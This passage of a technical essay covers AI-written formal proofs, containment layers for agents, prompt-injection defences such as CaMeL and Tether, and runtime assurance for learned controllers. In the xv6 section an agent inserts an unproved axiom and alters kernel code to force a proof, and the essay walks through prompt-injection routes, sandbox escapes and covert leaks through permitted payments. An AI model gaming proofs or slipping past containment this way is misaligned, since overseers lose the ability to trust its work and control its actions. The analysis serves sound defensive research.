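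*AlgoVeri* (2026) set 77 harder tasks, each a classical algorithm with matching specifications in all three languages. Single models solved well under half of them. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), a system that searches for Lean proofs by splitting them into smaller ones, later solved 62.3 per cent of the same tasks. This suggests that the low Lean scores came partly from how the earlier tests ran the models. It does not show that Lean is the better language, because the system may have used much more computing per task.

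| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| *AlgoVeri*, Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| *Goedel-Code-Prover* on the same tasks | – | – | 62.3% |

Models do better when the program already exists and only the proof is missing. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 such tasks, the best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1 about a year later. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes a test closer to real engineering, with 849 proof tasks from eight open-source Verus projects. The best combination of 2025 models and tools solved over 80 per cent of them.

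Agents that can run the checker and revise their work for hours have gone further. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 all 318 lemmas of a Coq library about regular languages, and it proved every one. Earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), an agent wrote and verified the core of an interpreter for 47 processor instructions in Rocq within 30 minutes, while a matching attempt in Dafny did not finish in that time. The paper attributes the difference to feedback: Rocq displays exactly what remains to be proved, whereas a Dafny solver that runs out of time gives little hint of what went wrong. By his own account in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) directed a small group of agents for five weeks to produce a chain of verified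 parts from application code down to a processor design sent for manufacture.

The fullest account of a large AI-assisted proof is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), which describes verifying the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Verifying the 6,657-line kernel took 102 days, with Claude Code agents writing the proofs. The proofs cover the compiled machine code and use the official formal model of the RISC-V processor, so they do not rely on a compiler being correct. One theorem shows that if a user types "echo hello world", the console can show only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages, however the processors' steps interleave and whenever the power fails.

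Even if both researchers worked on all 102 days, their work took under 0.6 person-years, compared with eleven for the seL4 proof. The comparison is rough because the xv6 proof covers several processors running the kernel at once but does not show that one program's data stay hidden from another, which the seL4 proofs do show. The agents produced about 1.27 million lines of Rocq, far too much for a person to read. That total includes the hardware framework and proofs about user programs.

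People still did much of the thinking. The researchers' prompts totaled about three times the length of their paper. Agents were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but poor at inventing abstractions and at working out which part of the kernel may access which data. Several times, an agent added lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, until the researchers discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal.

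The result also weakens the advice from HACMS against verifying existing code. Fisher and colleagues gave that advice because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together. Nobody wrote xv6 with verification in mind, yet the researchers changed little beyond fixing the 11 bugs that the proof exposed, ten of them in the kernel. One of these escaped testing because developers ran xv6 only on an emulator whose default setting differs from the RISC-V standard. On a processor that follows the standard, the kernel would have received memory traps that it could not handle. When the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours.

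### Trusting a proof from an untrusted author

Nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote these proofs. It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct, whoever suggested it. Similarly, finding a proof may take millions of attempts by an error-prone or even hostile system, but the proof checker only has to go through the finished proof.

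The checker confirms that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement is worth proving. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a British research programme, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people must audit. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) therefore has a person review what the AI is trying to prove.

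An AI system can obtain a worthless proof by adding a false assumption, from which any statement follows, or by replacing the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues encountered both problems and wrote filters against them. They then inspected a sample of the successful solutions and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated from the original. In these cases the models had proved exactly what the specification required, so they had not cheated. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a Lean benchmark called CLEVER, found that automatically scoring specifications by their equivalence to a reference specification obscures some of what current agents can certify.

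The same thing happened in the xv6 project. One agent, stuck on a function with a bug it had not noticed, altered the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The theorem that files survive a crash had a more instructive flaw. It assumed that the machine always restarts with a fresh disk, not the one the crash left behind, so it proved nothing about crashes. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was complete.

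Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main safeguard is a single theorem about the whole system. If an agent gives one function too weak a specification, the proof of another part that depends on it will normally fail, so people can concentrate on the final statement. For the console theorem, that statement and the definitions beneath it take up 4,627 lines, plus 21,212 lines for the processor model. That is a tiny fraction of the proof, but about four times as long as the kernel's source code. People relying on the proof have to trust this text, though the processor model is easier to trust because other projects share it and the researchers tested it against an emulator and real processor designs.

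### How proved systems have failed

Engineers have found many bugs in verified software, mostly in parts that were assumed correct rather than proved. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by review and testing, in three systems that each run across several networked computers. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code met unverified code, for instance in routines that read files or network messages, and others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

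Compilers show the same pattern. Csmith, a tool that tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, had found 325 bugs in them by 2011. Some were in CompCert's front end, which the proof did not yet cover, and in its model of the hardware. After about six CPU-years of testing, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in CompCert's verified middle part, though it had found such errors in every other compiler tested. CompCert's developers later fixed the front end and verified it too.

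A more recent test, described in *who watches the watchers*, targeted lean-zip, a compression library with a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent attacked the library with more than 105 million malformed or random inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs, and a way to make the library's unverified archive reader stop working.

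Hardware can also break a guarantee even when every instruction produces the correct result. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in January 2018, exploit processors that run instructions early based on a guess about what the program will do next. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but traces remain in its cache, and an attacker can recover secrets from them by timing later operations. The seL4 confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. A proof can also rely on an incorrect model of the hardware. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the official RISC-V model let one processor restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. They noticed the error because it made a proof impossible, and they might have missed an error that made a proof easier.

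The most worrying recent failure was in a proof checker. In July 2026 a repository appeared with a purported Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof and reported no added axioms. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that the kernel failed to check one kind of expression properly, so code running inside Lean could make the kernel treat one type of data as another and then accept a proof of any statement, including 0 = 1. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the false proof. A researcher identified the bug three days after the repository appeared, and a fix was available the next day.

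Only deliberately constructed code is likely to trigger such a bug, but that is less reassuring when an AI system writes the proofs and gains by having them accepted. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Months earlier, *Goedel-Code-Prover* had argued that Lean's small kernel guarantees correctness however unpredictable the AI's proof attempts are. A small kernel leaves less room for mistakes, but that guarantee still assumes the kernel itself is correct.

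### The floor under the risk

These failures bear on P(not *A*), the chance that some assumption of a proof is false. If that chance is 1 per cent, the proof alone cannot bring the bound on the forbidden harm below 1 per cent. Even if each assumption has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being false, twenty of them can leave a 2 per cent chance that at least one is.

Three hundred clean trials also give a bound of 1 per cent, but that bound is on the failure rate for each use, so a system that passes them could still fail thousands of times in a million uses. The proof's 1 per cent is the chance that the guarantee is void. That leaves a 99 per cent chance that the harm never occurs in a million uses, even if an attacker chooses the inputs.

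For a new system, 1 per cent may be optimistic. All three distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had at least one false assumption. To get below the floor, engineers need evidence from outside the proof. They can test the assumptions directly. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool for this that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Engineers can also show that a false assumption would seldom lead to the harm. If it did so one time in twenty, a 1 per cent chance of a false assumption would mean a 0.05 per cent risk of the harm. But one in twenty could be far too low if an attacker is looking for false assumptions.

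Another option is a second barrier that rests on different assumptions. If each barrier has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in ten thousand. If half of each barrier's 1 per cent instead comes from a component they share, such as a processor or a proof checker, the chance that both fail is slightly over 0.5 per cent, about fifty times higher. Using different components may not be enough, since Lean's kernel and Nanoda were separate programs and both accepted the same false proof.

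## Can verified software stop an untrusted model from doing harm?

The containment layer is the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, and engineers can verify it like any other program. Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, rests the whole guarantee on this layer. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even if the model is badly trained, controlled by an attacker or smarter than its makers.

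### A payment limit that holds for any model

Suppose that an agent may pay recipients on a list *L*, up to a total of 1,000 a day. The model can act only by requesting Pay(*r*, *x*), where *r* is a recipient and *x* is a whole number, zero or more. This is a typed action interface: a declaration fixes in advance every form an action can take. The layer starts each day with spent = 0 and handles each request like this:

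```
on request Pay(r, x):
    if r is in L and spent + x <= 1000:
        spent = spent + x
        send x to r
    else:
        refuse
```

The agent first asks to pay a listed supplier 600. This is within the limit, so the payment goes through and `spent` becomes 600. The agent then asks to pay 500. That would bring the total to 1,100, which is over the limit, so the layer blocks the payment and `spent` stays at 600. A later request for 400 would go through.

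The invariant is that *spent* equals the total sent that day and is at most 1,000. It holds at the start, when both numbers are 0. Suppose it holds when a request arrives, and let *r* and *x* be any values the type allows. If the test passes, both numbers grow by *x*, and the test ensures that the new total is at most 1,000. If the test fails, neither number changes. Unlisted recipients get nothing, because money goes out only after the test passes. No step of this proof depends on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is trying to steal money.

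The proof depends on the declared type of *x*. If *x* could be negative, the agent could follow its payment of 600 with a request for −5,000. This would pass the test and lower *spent* to −4,400, so a payment of 5,400 would also pass. If the bank ignored the negative payment, the agent would have paid out 6,000 in one day.

The proof also does not establish that recipients are honest. If a listed supplier is a fraud, the agent can pay it 1,000 every day without breaking a rule, and the guarantee only limits the loss to 30,000 over 30 days.

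### The theorem

More generally, a system in state *s* receives an action *a*, produces an event *e* and moves to a new state *s*′. An event is either an effect on the outside world, such as a payment, or a refusal, which has no effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true or false for each step. In the example, Π requires *e* to be a refusal or a payment that goes to a listed recipient and keeps the day's total within 1,000.

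Moon and Varshney use a short abstract model *M* and a detailed model *I* of the containment layer, each with its own version of the policy. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Every step of *M* satisfies Π*ₘ*, whatever sequence of actions *M* receives.
2. *I* refines *M*, as a program refines its abstract model, and each pair of matching steps also has the same action and corresponding events. If the step of *M* satisfies Π*ₘ*, the step of *I* satisfies Π*ᵢ*.

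Every step of *I* therefore satisfies Π*ᵢ*. As in ordinary refinement, *M* can follow any run of *I* with the same actions, and *M* never breaks its policy. This argument uses only the actions themselves, so it holds whether the AI chooses them at random or by studying everything that has happened so far.

Moon and Varshney declare the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no body, so Dafny's proofs must hold for any value of the action type that it might return. Verification researchers call this havoc. Dafny also checks a further refinement that links the detailed model to executable Dafny code. A compiler, which is part of the trusted base, then translates this code into Python.

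The detailed model also leaves out concurrency. If the deployed layer handled the requests for 600 and 500 at the same time on two processors, both processors might read `spent` as 0, and a total of 1,100 would go out.

The theorem is about events in a model. Applying it to the real world also requires assuming that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the interface and appears as an event. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity".

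### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines for building agents. A PocketFlow agent is a graph of small tasks, and a dispatch loop picks the next task based on the action the current one returns. They verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action. The policy allows the agent to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only listed tools and take no more than a fixed number of steps.

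This policy has two gaps. It restricts which tools the agent may call but not what the agent does with them, so if the list includes a general command line, the agent can do anything that command line allows. The file rule requires each path to begin with the name of the workspace folder, but operating systems read ".." as "the folder above", so /work/../secrets begins with /work but leads outside it. Unless other code resolves such paths first, the agent can read files outside the workspace without breaking the rule that Dafny proved.

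Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs in an automated pipeline. An AI system that can see the code may write a specification that only describes what the code does. The step that writes the safety property is therefore given only the interface and a fixed template, and later steps have access to the code but cannot change the property. The result must then parse and type-check within 30 seconds. Dafny must also reject a version of the proof with its invariant removed, since otherwise the specification is too weak. Finally, Dafny must reject a version into which an AI system has inserted a plausible modelling error.

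Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. All the specifications passed the three checks, and Dafny verified each path through the graphs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. But one specification was partly empty. The template had a field for tool calls but none for documents, and in a comparison run where the AI system could see the code while writing the property, it left the tool-call field unused. The rule "every tool call is on the list" was then true only because no tool calls were ever recorded, and the proof did not limit which documents the agent read. With the code hidden, the AI system used the tool-call field to represent documents, which gave the rule some content.

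Four runs are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, but they show that a specification can pass all three checks and still fail to restrict the action that matters. Moon and Varshney also fed the compiled program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This test relies on the layer's own records, so it cannot detect effects that bypass the layer.

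*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a related design for financial agents. An AI system translates a firm's written rules into Lean, and a trade goes ahead only if Lean can prove that it complies. The translation is the weak point because written rules can be ambiguous. One sample rule forbids "trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital", which could limit each trade or the day's total. On the first reading, ten trades could commit all the capital, and Lean cannot check which reading the compliance officer meant. The quoted checking time of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon's access-control language Cedar, not from a test of a trading agent.

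### Does every effect pass through the interface?

Effect exclusivity fails if the agent can reach a file, a network or another program by a route that the layer does not model. It can also fail because of a flaw in the underlying software. In April 2026 researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that had let programs gain extra privileges for nearly a decade. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, where the operating system restricts what a program can touch. Sandboxes also have limits. In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from test environments.

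The assumption is most plausible for a narrow interface such as Pay. Coding agents are harder to contain because they run shell commands, and one command can start a script that opens files and network connections that don't appear in the command. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, records the resulting calls to the operating system and holds back network traffic. It infers what the command did from these records. If the policy allows all of it, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

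Tether also labels files by sensitivity. Suppose an agent is allowed to upload public reports to a website but not the company's confidential inventory. It uploads report.txt, copies the inventory into that file and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether refuses the second because the file now carries the inventory's label. Tether would still refuse if the agent first passed the data through temporary files, because the label follows each copy.

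Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their policy of 24 rules maintains seven safety properties over action sequences of any length. One is that data labelled secret never leaves the local machine. The proofs assume that Tether infers actions correctly. The team tested this assumption by having an AI agent try to break the rules in ten tasks. The attack success rate was 40 per cent against an early version, which had gaps such as not tracking hard links (second names for the same file), and fell to zero over three versions.

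On recorded runs from two benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7 per cent of 1,590 harmless runs. In the team's comparison, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6 per cent of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. But the team had refined Tether's policy on runs from these benchmarks, so Tether may wrongly block harmless runs more often on new tasks.

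The scope is also narrow, covering only runs in which Tether could trace every action. It excludes 36.3 per cent of runs in one benchmark and 71.5 per cent in the other because they used background processes or databases. Tether can block those operations but cannot follow data through them. A further 28.2 and 22.1 per cent of runs, respectively, could be judged only by reading their content, which no monitor of this type does.

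Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. The theorem does hold regardless of capability, but its assumptions become less likely to hold, because a more capable model is better at finding gaps in the interface.

### Tracking where data came from

A payment limit does not stop an email from tricking the agent into paying the wrong listed supplier. This attack, called prompt injection, hides instructions in material the agent reads. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, counters it by tracking where each piece of data came from and limiting where it may go.

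*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design works. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools and can only return values such as a name or a number. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. A policy checks these tags before each tool call.

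For the request "Pay the invoice in my latest email", the program might be

```
email = latest_email()
invoice = quarantined_model("find the payee and amount", email)
send_money(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
```

The privileged model writes this before anything opens the email, so an instruction hidden in the email to delete the user's files cannot add a deletion step. A hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return a thief's account number. A policy that payees must come from a trusted source would block that payment, but it would also block the honest one, because the genuine invoice arrives by email too.

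CaMeL protects against hostile data but depends on the privileged model being trustworthy. An untrustworthy model could write a thief's account number directly into the program. CaMeLoT adds a check before the program runs, but it treats constants in the program as trusted, so it would not block the payment. Containment verification doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy, so a verified payment limit around CaMeL would at least cap the loss.

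CaMeL has no soundness proof of its own, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in its tracking. A version of a classic example shows one of them. Suppose that the account balance is secret:

```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, tmp becomes False and CaMeL marks it as secret. The fourth line then changes nothing, so rich stays True, CaMeL never marks it as secret, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, rich becomes False and no email goes out. Either way, the stranger learns whether the balance is above 1,000.

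CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking does not cover. Each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret through whether the policy blocked it, so 256 attempts could reveal a 256-bit encryption key.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, that closes these gaps. They proved in Lean that changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers the interpreter that calls the model. An agent written in the language resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks on simulated banking tasks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could make the payment because its design lets the planning model mark chosen untrusted data as trusted before seeing it. Removing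 that option blocks the attack but also blocks some legitimate payments.

Systems of several agents create another gap. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated it in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. A coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its message to a notification agent. That agent treated the message as a trusted request from its user and sent the email.

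Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy is to send data separately from instructions and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy. But the attacks also never succeeded against GPT-5.5 without any defence, so they are too weak to show how much the strongest models benefit from these defences.

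### The cost in usefulness

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, Slack, banking and travel tasks together with prompt injections. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the original result was that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests found similar security, but most also found a large loss of usefulness. Two of these tests come from papers that propose rival defences, *AgentSys* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026), whose authors had little reason to optimise CaMeL's performance.

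| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 30% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 49 of 97 (51%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 (38%) |

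The last two rows combine results for two models and count only the attacked runs that finished. They are the most informative because they compare the same system with and without its data policies. Turning the policies on stopped the few attacks that had succeeded without them, but almost halved the number of completed tasks.

That looks like a poor trade-off partly because of how the benchmark is built. In 97 of its 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a step that a legitimate plan would never contain, so writing the plan first usually defeats it. A real attacker who knew the design would concentrate on attacks like those in the other 47 pairings, where the policies matter more.

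Committing to a plan can itself lower task success. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL with no data policies lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the program could not adapt to information that emerged during the task. Better models can anticipate more of these surprises, so this loss should keep shrinking. The loss from data policies may not, because even a more capable model can't pay an account named in an email if the policy forbids using one.

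Checking the plan before it runs can avoid some of the waste. CaMeLoT searches every path through the program for violations and sends any it finds to the planner, which can then repair the plan. It can also enforce rules about the whole plan, such as a rule that every incident ticket the agent opens must later be resolved or escalated, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call separately. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies as CaMeLoT rules. The other six depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can read a shared file.

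Another option is to ask a person whenever a policy blocks something, but attacks are rare, so most blocks would be false alarms. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent, like Tether's, produces about 470 false alarms for every attack. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests in a row are likely to approve a harmful one too.

### Harm through permitted actions

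An agent can also cause harm while obeying every rule, for example by leaking secrets through permitted payments. Suppose that Pay had a field for a payment reference of up to 100 characters. With 64 possible characters, each would carry 6 bits, so one reference could carry 600 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Even without that field, the agent can encode almost 10 bits in each payment by choosing an amount from 1 to 1,000. At one payment a day, an accomplice on the list would have the whole key in 26 days.

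Text can also change what people do. An agent that is allowed to write to the accounts department could persuade someone there to add a fraudulent supplier to *L*, and payments to that supplier would then satisfy the policy. The proof does not cover how names get onto the list.

Coding agents raise the same problem, because people and other programs run the code they write. An agent with permission to edit a project could add a back door, which might later run on a machine the agent cannot reach. Sistla and colleagues list malicious edits to permitted files among the attacks that no formal runtime monitor can prevent. A person or a second model has to review the code, and either could miss the back door.

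A narrower interface helps with payments. Pay(*r*, *x*) could become PayInvoice(*n*), where *n* must be the number of an unpaid invoice that a person has approved. The agent then no longer chooses the recipient, the amount or any text, and can pass information only through which invoices it pays and when. But it also can't pay a deposit, split a bill or pay a supplier who sends no invoice.

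## Can a learned controller be kept within proven physical limits?

A learned controller is a neural network that operates a machine such as a car or a pump. Whether a command is safe depends on the machine's physical state, since holding a steady speed is fine on an empty road but not 30 metres from a stopped lorry. Engineers who have equations for how the machine responds to commands can prove limits on the machine's behaviour without proving anything about the network.

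### A monitor and a backup

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as pairing an unverified advanced controller, which normally runs the machine, with a simple baseline controller kept in reserve. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the baseline controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

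Suppose a learned controller drives a car towards an obstacle at 20 m/s, the fastest a limiter allows, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping from speed *v* at deceleration *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), which is 40 metres here. The monitor checks the distance every half second, and the car can travel another 10 metres between checks, so the backup must take over at 50 metres.

The proof resembles the one for the payment limit. If a check finds the car at least 50 metres away, it will be at least 40 metres away at the next check, and the backup can still stop it from there. If a check finds it closer than 50 metres, the backup brakes at once. The proof holds whatever the learned controller does, but it relies on the limiter. If the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the backup would have to take over at about 57 metres.

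On a wet road the brakes might manage only 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 metres to stop and 60 metres in all, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the worst case the backup starts braking 40 metres away, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Engineers could set the threshold at 60 metres for all weather, though the car would then sometimes brake needlessly on dry roads. But ice that allows only 1 m/s² would require 210 metres, and if that threshold applied everywhere, the learned controller would hardly ever drive in traffic.

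Verifying the backup can be hard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two approaches. One relies on verifying the backup, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. The other assumes nothing about the backup. Software computes the path the backup would follow while the machine runs and checks whether it is safe, and the machine can always revert to the latest path that passed. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of this second kind is safe. In one case study, the design prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

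In the traditional design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let the learned controller resume when the danger has passed and retrain it so that the backup has to step in less often. They tried this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

### Shielding

A shield constrains individual actions instead of replacing the whole controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed shields for systems that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or checks each action the learner chooses and replaces the unsafe ones.

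An action can be unsafe long before anything goes wrong. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) therefore defines safety as a game between the controller and its environment. A state is safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids every forbidden state forever, whatever the environment does. Software can find the safe states by starting with all the permitted states and removing any where no action is guaranteed to keep the system within the remaining states. Each removal may leave other states without such an action, so the software repeats the process until there are no more states to remove.

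Suppose a pump adds 2 litres a minute to a 100-litre tank, people draw between 0 and 1 litre a minute, and the pump must run for at least three minutes each time it starts. A rule that checked only the next minute would let the pump start at 98 litres. If nobody drew water, the tank would be full after one minute and then overflow. The shield prevents the pump from starting above 94 litres, because three minutes of pumping can add 6 litres.

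This method needs a finite list of states, which grows very quickly with the number of variables. Twelve variables with ten possible values each give a trillion states. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the process by generating a model from the training environment and computing the shield once, before training begins. But its demonstrations use small grid worlds, such as a slippery path beside lava. The agent can slip into the lava by chance, so the user has to choose a risk threshold.

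### Control barrier functions

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so nobody can list every state of a car. A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula instead. It is a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive only in safe states. In each of those states, some available action must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a fixed positive number. Well inside the safe set, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, where *h* is 0, it may not fall at all.

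If the machine always meets the condition, the product *h*·eᵅᵗ never decreases, because its rate of change, (d*h*/d*t* + α*h*)·eᵅᵗ, is at least zero. At any later time *t*, *h* is therefore at least its starting value times e⁻ᵅᵗ. This lower bound shrinks but never becomes negative, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, call this property forward invariance.

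For the car, a suitable choice is *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. If *u* is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*(1 + *u*/5). Full braking makes this zero, so some action always meets the condition. With α at 0.5 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the condition works out as follows.

| Distance to obstacle | *h* | What the car must do |
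|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 | Not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

A filter can pass the learned controller's command through if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitute the nearest command that does. The car then slows gradually, whereas Simplex would switch abruptly to full braking. These figures assume continuous control, so a car that updates its commands every half second would also need an extra margin.

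Finding *h* is the difficult part. The obvious choice, *h* = *d*, doesn't work, because a car 1 metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s has a positive *h* but can't stop in time. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) has separate sections on machines with limited brakes or motors and on quantities that an action affects only indirectly. Even the better formula fails on the wet road, because full braking at 4 m/s² gives d*h*/d*t* = −4 at the edge of the set, so no available action meets the condition.

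### Certificates that a network proposes and a checker tests

A barrier function is an example of a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check and that, if valid, proves the desired property. Another example is a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at a resting point. It assigns each state a number *V*, like energy, that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else in a region, and decreasing along every path. Any path that stays in the region must then converge to the resting point.

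For complicated systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as *V* and use a sound checker to accept or reject it. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, tried this on the system

d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *xy*, d*y*/d*t* = −*y*.

A natural guess, *V* = *x*² + *y*², fails at the point (3, 2), where *x* grows at a rate of 3, *y* shrinks at a rate of 2, and *V* therefore rises at 2·3·3 − 2·2·2 = 10. No number of samples from within a distance of 1 of the resting point at (0, 0) would reveal this failure, because *V* falls everywhere in that area.

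The checker in Abate and colleagues' method searches the whole region for such a counterexample. The method adds any it finds, along with 20 random points nearby, to the training data and retrains the network. For this system and a region of radius 100, the third candidate passed. Because the checker considers every point in the region, the result is a proof about the equations, regardless of how the network found the candidate.

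Abate and colleagues proved stability in this way for four systems with two or three state variables, over regions with radii of 100 to 1,000, in 0.3 to 33 seconds. In their comparison, the method of *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), which trains a controller together with its certificate, reached only a radius of 1 and had to exclude a small area around the resting point. But the systems Abate and colleagues tested contained no controller. Runs using certificate networks with two hidden layers also timed out on every region with a radius above 100. The loop may never finish, and failing to find a certificate doesn't show that a system is unstable.

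Other papers have extended the approach. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) uses the same loop to find barrier functions. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses one network as the controller and another as the certificate, so its checker must also account for every output the controller can produce. Its largest example is a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 state variables counting position, orientation and their rates of change. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the certificate, and an automatic solver or Lean checks it.

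All of these proofs apply to supplied equations. If nobody knows the equations, a second network can learn them from data, as in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022). The certificate then needs enough margin to cover the difference between the learned equations and the real ones. Measurements show that difference only at the points sampled, so bounding it everywhere else requires assuming a limit on how abruptly the real system's behavior can change between those points.

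### Random disturbances

A gust of wind can raise *V* even when the controller acts correctly, so a system with random disturbances needs a weaker condition. *V* must be a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one. For example, a player who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching $100 in a game that is fair or worse. If the chance were 2 per cent, the player could stop on reaching $100 and would expect to finish with at least $2, but the expected total in such a game can't exceed the starting $1.

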